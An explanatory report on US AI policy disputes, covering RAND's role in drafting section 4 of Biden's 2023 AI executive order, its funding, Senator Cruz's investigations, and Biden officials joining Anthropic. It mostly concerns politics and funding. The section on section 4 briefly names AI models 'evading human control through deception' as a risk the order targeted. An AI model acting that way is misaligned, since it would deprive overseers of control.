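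| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund on emerging technology and security | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre; research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Open Philanthropy |
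| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training programme; graduate school; China research centre; research fund | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Longterm Wiki |

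RAND had revenue of more than $350 million in 2023, according to Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. The two gifts that year came to less than 5 percent of that, a far smaller share than at CSET. RAND as a whole could easily have done without the money, but its AI work could not have done so as easily, since much of the money went there.

The terms of the gifts also differed from those of most RAND contracts. Matheny told Schneider that a sponsor normally "owns" the question and RAND owns the results. Matheny could spend all the gifts made before September 2025 at his discretion, so he could choose the questions. Open Philanthropy therefore had little control over any particular study. It had chosen Matheny rather than particular studies, and said his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it.

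There is no public record of whether the April 2023 gift paid the researchers who worked on the order. The October gift came in the month of the signing, too late to have paid for much of the drafting, although RAND may have known it was coming. The $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center most strongly suggests a link to the order, because the centre's director, according to Cruz's letter, is Jeff Alstott, the main RAND scientist in the dispute, but it arrived ten months after Biden signed.

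### What section 4 required

The order directed over 50 federal bodies to carry out more than 100 actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). The argument about RAND mainly concerns section 4, on safety and security.

That section relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The text published by the Federal Register (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks were helping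 non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

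Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This requirement covered clusters that were housed in one data centre, had fast enough connections, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, training a model at the general threshold would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer, because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

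Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Another part of section 4 encouraged companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Section 4 did not require developers to obtain permission before training or releasing a model. The order was also much narrower than Cruz claimed in his letter, where he wrote that it let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI model. Alstott had told the Senate that 10^26 operations was several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026) more accurately calls the order "light-touch", but some provisions pointed towards firmer rules. The Department of Homeland Security had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help people make weapons of mass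 destruction, and officials had to take steps towards making AI risk guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. His own AI order came three days later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also dates it to 23 January. Fox News, however, attributed the revocation to that later order.

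### What RAND conceded and denied

Cruz's letter contains the fullest account of what Politico reported in December 2023. Days before the signing, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Politico reported that a senior information scientist, which was Alstott's title, and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

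DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) went further, saying that RAND's consulting included drafting the final documents. DailyAI was relaying Politico's report, so this isn't independent confirmation. Cruz also claimed less, though he had every reason to quote the strongest version.

In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. The spokesperson said RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers".

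These statements are compatible, since Matheny could truthfully have said in 2023 that RAND was helping without having drafted anything himself. The denial is narrow, though, because a president can shape what his staff recommend without editing their drafts. Matheny ran the organisation and decided how to spend Open Philanthropy's gifts, and Alstott described his Senate testimony as building on Matheny's own testimony to Congress. Matheny had testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023 (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny 2023).

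RAND's point that officials requested its help deserves some weight, because advising the government is its business and it manages four federally funded research centres for that purpose. But the White House was asking people it knew well. Alstott, like Matheny, had worked at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. We also can't tell from an official's request for help who thought of the provisions.

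An AI researcher told Politico, in a remark that Liberty Nation repeated, that helping an administration draft its own priorities was technical assistance. But RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, the researcher said, which made it an "influence operation". The label is loaded, since most think tanks exist to recommend things. Still, the spokesperson conceded that RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions, which is what the researcher objected to.

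The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that people within RAND had accused it of pushing an effective altruist agenda. RAND's spokesperson told Fox that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI. Matheny had earlier told Schneider that most RAND researchers pick their own projects with little direction from above.

The drafts of the order would show how much of it RAND wrote, but they are not public. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to list everyone who had worked on the order. The conflict-of-interest law for borrowed federal staff would not have applied to researchers who advised from outside the government, so there may be no ethics agreement or pay report to find.

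### The six recommendations

Cruz's letter claims that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Mitt Romney of Utah was the senior Republican. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists the head of CSET among the other witnesses.

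The recommendations in Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, compare with section 4 as follows.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) must report to the government, have adequate cybersecurity and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report large clusters; proposed cloud rules cover foreign customers only; no cybersecurity standard for clusters | In part |
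| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure against theft and leaks | Same threshold; developers report their security measures, with no minimum standard | In part |
| Independent assessment before training, during it and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers report red-team results; agencies write guidelines and build testing tools; no mandatory independent review and no power to hold a model | No |
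| A safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | No safe harbour | No |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know their customers | A framework encourages customer screening; federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | In part |
| Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) | The same framework encourages screening of orders; the order sets no length | In part |

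The order adopted four of the six in weaker form and left out the other two, so Cruz's claim is wrong. If "captures" only meant that the order addressed the same subject, the claim about independent testing would be true, but the one about a safe harbour would still be false.

The White House left out Alstott's proposal for an independent assessment, and that omission matters more than the count. Alstott compared the assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and it was the only proposal that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. If RAND had been free to write section 4 as it liked, it would probably have included the proposal. But the White House may have omitted it because Alstott was addressing Congress, which can create powers that a president cannot create by order.

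The closest match between the two texts, which appeared 41 days apart, is the figure of 10^26 operations. This is the best evidence in the comparison that they had a common origin.

### Why a match would not prove authorship

Even six perfect matches would not show who influenced whom. RAND may have given the White House the threshold. Alternatively, White House staff may already have settled on it, and Alstott, who was in touch with them, may have recommended to the Senate what he knew they favoured. RAND and the White House may also both have taken it from other specialists. The threshold is a round power of ten just above the largest existing systems, which is an unsurprising choice.

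Biden's notice to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, presents the cloud rules as further steps under Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Trump's order already dealt with foreigners who used American cloud services for cyberattacks, and Biden's extended it to the training of large AI models. Part of the idea of checking cloud customers therefore came from a Republican president, though a reader who knew only Alstott's testimony might credit RAND with it.

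Other groups had also made recommendations to Biden. In August 2023 the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, urged him to issue an AI order immediately and to set up a White House council on AI. He did both, but that resemblance doesn't prove that the center wrote that part of the order. Anyone looking for Democratic influence would also have more reason to look at the center than at RAND. The center wanted the order to make the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" binding on the federal government, and it wanted a national AI strategy to address jobs and discrimination. Alstott's six recommendations, by contrast, concerned computing clusters, model security and pandemics.

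RAND's admission is good evidence that it contributed to the order, but not that the order would have been different without RAND or without Open Philanthropy's money.

The inference from the policy to a party is even weaker. Trump's revocation made the order a partisan matter, and Republicans such as Cruz attacked it as a plan for government control. But in June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It provides for a voluntary arrangement, set out in the Federal Register, under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On government access before release, Trump's order is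 closer to Alstott's third recommendation than section 4 of Biden's was, although Alstott wanted mandatory assessments and a power to hold models back.

### The House Science Committee's letter

Democrats as well as Republicans questioned the research behind AI safety policy. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that the order had put in charge of AI safety guidelines. NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and planned to fund outside research through it.

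Three Republicans and three Democrats signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, led it. The signers complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from outside criticism. They wanted NIST to award money openly and to hold AI safety researchers to the same scientific standards as everyone else it funded. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reported that they also asked for a briefing on how the grants would work.

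The text of the letter does not name RAND, but DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that a passage about unsupported claims, secrecy and research without peer review cited a RAND report as an example. The report had concluded that large language models could help people plan and carry out a biological attack. Alstott went further in September, telling the Senate that existing models could already help with attacks that would cause pandemics. The committee's complaint about evidence would also have applied to that claim, since his written testimony gave no study to support it.

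The letter is about who receives research money and how good the research is. It is dated a day or two before Politico reported on RAND's role in drafting the order, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to that report. DailyAI took the letter as a sign that Congress feared RAND's influence over regulation, but one citation is weak evidence for that.

The signers also did not want to stop the institute's work. In February 2024, Lofgren and two other signers, the Democrat Haley Stevens and the Republican Jay Obernolte, asked House appropriators to give the institute another $10 million. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) lists three more members who joined them, two of them Republicans.

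## Senator Cruz's 2024 investigations

In his first letters about AI staffing, in July 2024, Ted Cruz accused rich technology donors of buying influence and said little about party politics. By September he was telling RAND that AI safety rules were a way for the Biden administration to censor Americans, and that people behind the rules were funding Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Democrats controlled the Senate, so he could request documents but could not compel their release on his own.

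### The July letters

On 1 July Cruz sent nearly identical letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Transportation. He began the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, by pointing out that agencies had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Yet Biden's executive order had given them more than 100 tasks, and in April the White House announced that they had finished every task due within 180 days. Cruz asked who had done the work, and suggested that outside organisations had lent the agencies staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

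Cruz gave two examples. Eric Schmidt had reportedly used the IPA to fund jobs for his associates at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Dustin Moskovitz, according to a March 2024 New York Post article, was paying fellows in AI posts at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were in effect shaping policy from inside the government to hold back competitors.

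The examples don't support that conclusion. Schmidt no longer ran Google, Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008, and Cruz offered no evidence that either company had paid for anyone. He overlooked a more relevant interest, Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which the Washington Examiner later made the focus of its own story. A footnote names two officials with ties to AI companies, Paul Christiano of the US AI Safety Institute, who had led a team at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Both had left those jobs, and Cruz did not show that anyone outside the government was paying either man.

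Cruz's questions were better than his argument, because complete answers would have shown whether fellows or ordinary civil servants did the AI work. He asked each agency to list everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme and to supply their written agreements. He also asked how many people it had hired for AI work since October 2023, how many existing employees had taken on AI tasks, and how many had moved to AI full time.

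Cruz's letters listed four ways agencies could finish the tasks: hire more staff, pause other projects, add to existing employees' duties, or bring in fellows. His Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, quotes that sentence but replaces the first three options with an ellipsis, which makes fellows look like the only option. Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the letters, repeated the shortened quotation. The government has more than two million civilian employees, so existing staff could plausibly have done much of the work.

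The puzzle also didn't fit some of the agencies well. In a footnote to the FTC letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz acknowledged that the order set no deadlines for independent agencies such as the FTC. The NSF had requested money to help support 1,630 IPA positions, and Cruz objected that its budget did not specify where the people came from or what they would work on. His request for that information was reasonable, but the NSF relied heavily on borrowed scientists long before the order, so one can infer little about AI from the number.

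### The case for disclosure

Cruz had stronger evidence for his complaint that agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The 2022 GAO report he cited found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme. OPM replied that agencies used it fairly rarely and entered the details in OPM's personnel database, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. GAO compared the database with agencies' own records and found it inaccurate or incomplete for people from outside the federal government.

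For example, a foundation that wants strict AI rules could fund a think tank that lends an analyst to the Commerce Department and keeps paying her. She could then help write the guidance that carries out a president's order, which Congress never voted on. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers her employer's finances but not the foundation's, and no public list shows that she works at the department. A company that opposes the guidance, or a senator voting on the department's budget, couldn't easily find out that a supporter of the policy paid one of its authors.

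That complaint is fair even if nobody acted in bad faith, and it would be just as fair if a nonprofit with industry donors lent staff to a Republican administration to loosen the rules.

Cruz's press release overstated the secrecy, though, in claiming that the public had "zero transparency". Journalists can request an assignment's written agreement under the Freedom of Information Act. The Washington Examiner did so for Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown scholar on loan to Biden's White House. But it published the records in April 2026, nearly four years after Jason Matheny, who had hired Buchanan, left the White House. That was far too late for anyone to comment on a policy while officials were writing it. If agencies had routinely published such agreements, Cruz could have checked the claim about Moskovitz's fellows before repeating it.

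### From Big Tech to the "Radical Left"

In the July letters, Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that would justify policing and perhaps censoring algorithms. The term refers to the concern that AI systems treat some groups unfairly.

At the end of July, the Senate Commerce Committee met to vote on several AI bills. In his opening statement, which appears in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz argued that companies exaggerate the danger of their products and then place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write the rules. He called this regulatory capture but did not name any of the employees. His accusation had changed since 1 July, when he was asking about fellows funded by donors.

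The press release presented Cruz's remarks as an account of what "Big Tech and the Radical Left" were doing together. Cruz also said Harris had led the administration's actions on AI. He mocked the idea of a bureaucracy that would protect people from disinformation, bias, climate change and the annihilation of the human race, as though the same group had asked for protection from all four.

He supported some AI rules. In the same speech he promoted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar against fake explicit images of real people, and accepted that AI probably posed some cybersecurity risks.

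### The letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to Matheny, RAND's president, on 13 September. The press release announced an "Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda", according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee published the letter, which has more than thirty footnotes, but they support some parts of its argument much better than others.

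| Cruz's claim | Evidence he cited | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The Biden administration pressed social media companies to suppress speech | A dissent in the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri*; press reports; an inspector general's report | Officials urged companies to remove posts; the Court did not rule on whether that was lawful |
| The administration saw AI rules as a new way to restrict speech | Harris's remarks at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 | Harris counted disinformation among AI's dangers; the words he quoted propose no limits on speech |
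| Section 4 of the order is a plan to control speech | The text of the order | Developers of very powerful models had to report on them; officials gained no power to remove content |
| RAND had a large part in section 4 | Matheny's and RAND's statements; Politico's reporting; Senate testimony by RAND's Jeff Alstott | RAND contributed; how much is disputed |
| RAND has close ties to AI companies that benefit from the order | Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust; a RAND adjunct's former seat on OpenAI's board; Open Philanthropy's gifts | Some ties were real; the letter does not show that the companies gained |
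| RAND had helped the administration censor social media | Two Homeland Security research contracts; a RAND report on virtual worlds | RAND studied misinformation for the government; nothing cited shows it had posts removed |
| Leaders of these organisations and companies are funding Harris's campaign | Two news articles | The letter gives no names or amounts |

The majority in *Murthy* dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Cruz attributed the dissent to Clarence Thomas, but Samuel Alito wrote it and Thomas joined it.

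The example of Tasha McCauley, the RAND adjunct who had been on OpenAI's board, shows that RAND employed someone who knew the company well, but she is an unlikely agent for it. She left the board in November 2023 when Sam Altman returned as chief executive, days after she and other directors had removed him. One of the articles in Cruz's footnote is about OpenAI's response to warnings from former board members that AI companies should not be left to govern themselves.

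In July Cruz had not clearly explained what Democrats would gain from AI rules. The charge of censorship provided an explanation. If safety standards silenced conservatives, the people who wrote them were helping Democrats, whatever their donors had intended, and Cruz could then extend his complaint about donors to the Democratic Party.

The sentence about Harris's campaign connects the two most directly, but it is among the worst documented in the letter. Cruz called it "unsurprising" that the leaders were funding her, given her views on AI. He could have taken the donors and amounts from federal filings. Moskovitz's long record of giving to Democrats makes the claim plausible for him, but it is not evidence about Matheny or the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Horizon. Donors might also have backed Harris for reasons unrelated to AI.

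### Open Philanthropy and the AI companies

Cruz also described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. A company usually funds and controls its charitable arm, but Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from a Facebook fortune, and it had itself given money to OpenAI.

A more accurate description would still have given Cruz something to investigate. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, held shares in Anthropic while the grantmaker funded work on rules for companies like it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos, mentions the marriage and quotes Moskovitz's later reply that the shares now sit entirely in his foundation, with "no personal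 benefit". The reply addresses his private wealth, but the foundation still has a financial stake in Anthropic's success.

### Misinformation and catastrophic risk

The censorship charge depends on conflating two kinds of research. Misinformation researchers study how false claims spread and what platforms or governments might do about them, which can include limits on speech. Catastrophic-risk researchers study, for example, whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control. They mostly propose testing models, securing them against theft and reporting on them.

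RAND's misinformation contracts came from the Department of Homeland Security. One, in September 2021, was to find out which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information, and another, in June 2022, was to draw up a research agenda. Taxpayers therefore paid for the work that Cruz called censorship, while Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND went to a training programme and research on emerging technology. Cruz linked the two because RAND had received both the contracts and the gifts.

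Cruz's best evidence of an overlap is a RAND paper on generative AI from April 2024. The paper suggested that the government consider requirements for "basic content moderation regimes", which might cover training data or filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who objects to government influence over speech has good reason to object. But the paper came out almost six months after Biden signed the order, so it can't show what RAND contributed to the order.

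Cruz's claim that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations also weakens his case. Even if the order had adopted them all, they would not have affected what Americans may say online, because none concerned misinformation.

The word "woke" has the same problem. Cruz wrote that companies would have to report how well their models met the "woke AI 'safety' standards" of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His footnote cites two parts of section 4 of the order, one on reporting by developers of powerful models and the other on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He may have meant the order's guidance on bias. The law firm Perkins Coie thought that NIST's role in keeping models free of racial and gender bias was probably what the Trump campaign meant by "radical left-wing ideas" in the order. Bias would be a real disagreement between the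 parties, but it is a different subject from the weapons threats in the provisions Cruz cited.

The administration did make the confusion easier. Biden put bias, jobs, consumer protection and catastrophic risk in one executive order, and section 4 called for work on labelling and detecting AI-generated content. At the summit in Britain, Harris argued that threats to democracy and to vulnerable people belonged alongside threats to humanity. Someone who heard that speech could reasonably conclude that the White House saw AI safety and disinformation as parts of one programme. But that doesn't mean RAND's specialists on biological weapons saw them that way, or that their donor was paying for such a programme.

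### What the agencies and RAND answered

Cruz gave the four agencies until 15 July to answer his letters. His staff had already contacted them without getting a response. Neither the agencies nor the committee appears to have published a reply. An agency may have replied privately, so the lack of a public reply is not evidence that it had something to hide. But without one, outsiders have been unable to test Cruz's theory about who carried out the order.

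Cruz gave RAND a deadline of 27 September. He wanted an account of its part in the order, a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023, the documents it had given the government since Biden took office, and the names of RAND staff who had received pay from another organisation. Those records could have helped to establish what RAND contributed to the order and whether donors had paid the people who worked on it. RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

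RAND's public comments came a year later, when Fox News asked about Matheny. A spokesperson denied that he had any role in crafting the order and said that much of RAND's analysis now concerned parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres, energy and biosecurity. This suggests that RAND would be glad to advise a Republican White House as well, as one would expect from an organisation that depends on government contracts.

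Buchanan gave the fullest defence of the IPA itself. He told the Washington Examiner in 2026 that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts. Cruz's office did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

### Cruz as chairman

Axios had said that the July letters could begin a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate. They won it in November 2024, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January, which gave him far more power to get the documents. He kept investigating AI groups but moved away from who paid for federal staff.

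The shift had begun before he took over. On 21 November 2024 (Capeloto, 2024, *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy*), Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, for failing to register as a foreign agent. In the extract in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he wrote that the centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He also complained about its conference on safety frameworks for the most advanced models, which is a much better guide to its work. He warned that the "radical left" would bring in European censorship if it imported European AI rules.

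In spring 2025 Cruz turned to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had received federal grants for work connected with Biden's order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls the forum a "woke AI nonprofit". Cruz's one telling detail was that after Trump revoked the order, the forum retitled an old press release about the grants so that it no longer mentioned the order. His July 2024 complaint had been about private donors paying for government staff, while this one was about the government paying a private group, but both were linked to Biden's AI policy.

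Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes an inquiry into whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" the companies. Jordan thus allowed that the companies might have been victims of the policy, whereas Cruz had told RAND that they benefited from it.

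Cruz also became friendlier to AI companies' views on regulation. In May 2025 he questioned Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the heads of AMD and CoreWeave, which sell chips and computing power. All four agreed that heavy European-style rules would be disastrous, and Cruz called this some of the day's most consequential testimony (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). In September he introduced a bill to let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). His committee then circulated endorsements from industry, including one from the chip designer Arm (Senate Commerce Committee, *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*).

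By the standard Cruz had applied in 2024, that support should also have raised the question of regulatory capture, since companies can profit from weak rules as well as strict ones. But the executives testified openly under their own names, unlike a fellow on an unpublished agreement.

Cruz continued to pursue the censorship half of his case. In October 2025 he released a report accusing the Biden administration of using the federal cybersecurity agency to press social media companies to police speech, and he held a hearing on such pressure the following week (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* (2025)). He does not appear to have published any findings on IPA fellows, although that part of his inquiry had the best evidence.

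Cruz has little time left to do so as chairman, because Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and he will lose the chair in January. Democrats have promised to investigate ties between the technology industry and Trump's White House, among other subjects (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

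## Biden officials who joined Anthropic

In 2024 Ted Cruz asked who was paying AI staff while they worked for the Biden administration. After Biden left office, critics turned to the jobs those staff took next. Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had all worked on AI in the Biden White House, took up roles with Anthropic in 2025. David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, later treated those roles as a sign of the company's politics.

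Unlike a fellowship sponsor, who pays a fellow while she is in office, a later employer starts paying an official only after she has left. The job can therefore have influenced policy only if she expected it, or at least hoped for it, while she was still in office.

### Two employees and an adviser

Kelly was a special assistant to Biden on economic policy and helped write the 2023 executive order, according to *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (Whitford, 2025). In February 2024 she became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025) and joined Anthropic in March.

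Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* says he led the development of export control policy. He had also been a senior fellow at CSET, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Exactly when he joined Anthropic is less clear than when Kelly did. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* called him a recent hire in mid-2025, and Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) lists him as Anthropic's head of national security for a panel on 17 July.

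Buchanan teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*, and The Daily Beast described him as an adviser to Anthropic. He is not an employee of the company.

| Person | Main posts under Biden | Role at Anthropic | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Special assistant to the president for economic policy; first director of the US AI Safety Institute | Employee: head of beneficial deployments | March 2025 |
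| Tarun Chhabra | Deputy assistant to the president; coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council | Employee: head of national security policy | By mid-July 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Outside adviser | By mid-2025 |

The Daily Beast named a fourth person, Benjamin Merkel, who was Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and then became a legislative analyst at Anthropic. He has attracted much less attention, probably because he had not worked on AI policy.

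### From irritation to accusation

In mid-2025, well before Sacks's public attack, The Information reported that Anthropic had "aggravated" people working on AI in the Trump administration by hiring several former Biden staffers, citing two people familiar with the situation. In June the company was about to give its top government relations job to a Republican, but it called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a new person under Heck would be the company's main contact in Washington, but he would not say which party that person belonged to.

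The Daily Beast wrote at about the same time that Democrats now had "their own AI company". Its reporters said they first noticed that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and a large Democratic donor, had joined Anthropic's board, and that the company opposed Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". They found the Biden staffers when they looked further. They also called the appointment of a Harvard economist "the cherry on the Trump resistance cake", but said nothing about her politics. The article was gossip and sympathetic to Anthropic, but the reporters had decided which party the company belonged to before they looked at its staff.

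In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Sacks had taken Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda. TechRepublic's summary of the article attributes this to the Journal's sources, not to Sacks himself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Journal that the company's aims had never had anything to do with being "woke" or opposing it. Before the 2024 election, however, he had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

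On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied to an essay in which Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

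That charge was about money, and a company that wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford could pursue them with either party's help. But within days the quarrel became partisan. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

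When the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Hoffman had said that his firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, which was a better reason to discount his praise.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei published a statement on 21 October arguing that Anthropic agreed with the administration on key areas of AI policy. He wrote that the company supported Trump's efforts to expand the energy supply, had publicly praised his AI Action Plan, and held a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department.

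He wrote that every major AI company had recruited policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic chose people for their expertise, not their politics. He gave no numbers and named no Republican employees, but he pointed to an advisory council that included senior officials from Trump's first term. Anthropic (2025) had announced the council on 27 August, after the irritation inside the administration had begun. Buchanan is also an adviser, so an assessment of partisan balance that counts the council members should count him too.

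Amodei was more persuasive on policy. Sacks wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike that moratorium, so almost every Republican senator voted the way Anthropic wanted. Amodei also defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law would apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups. This is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic backed SB 53 to crush small rivals. It doesn't fully answer Sacks's complaint, which was about the combined effect of many states' laws.

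### The post of 1 March 2026

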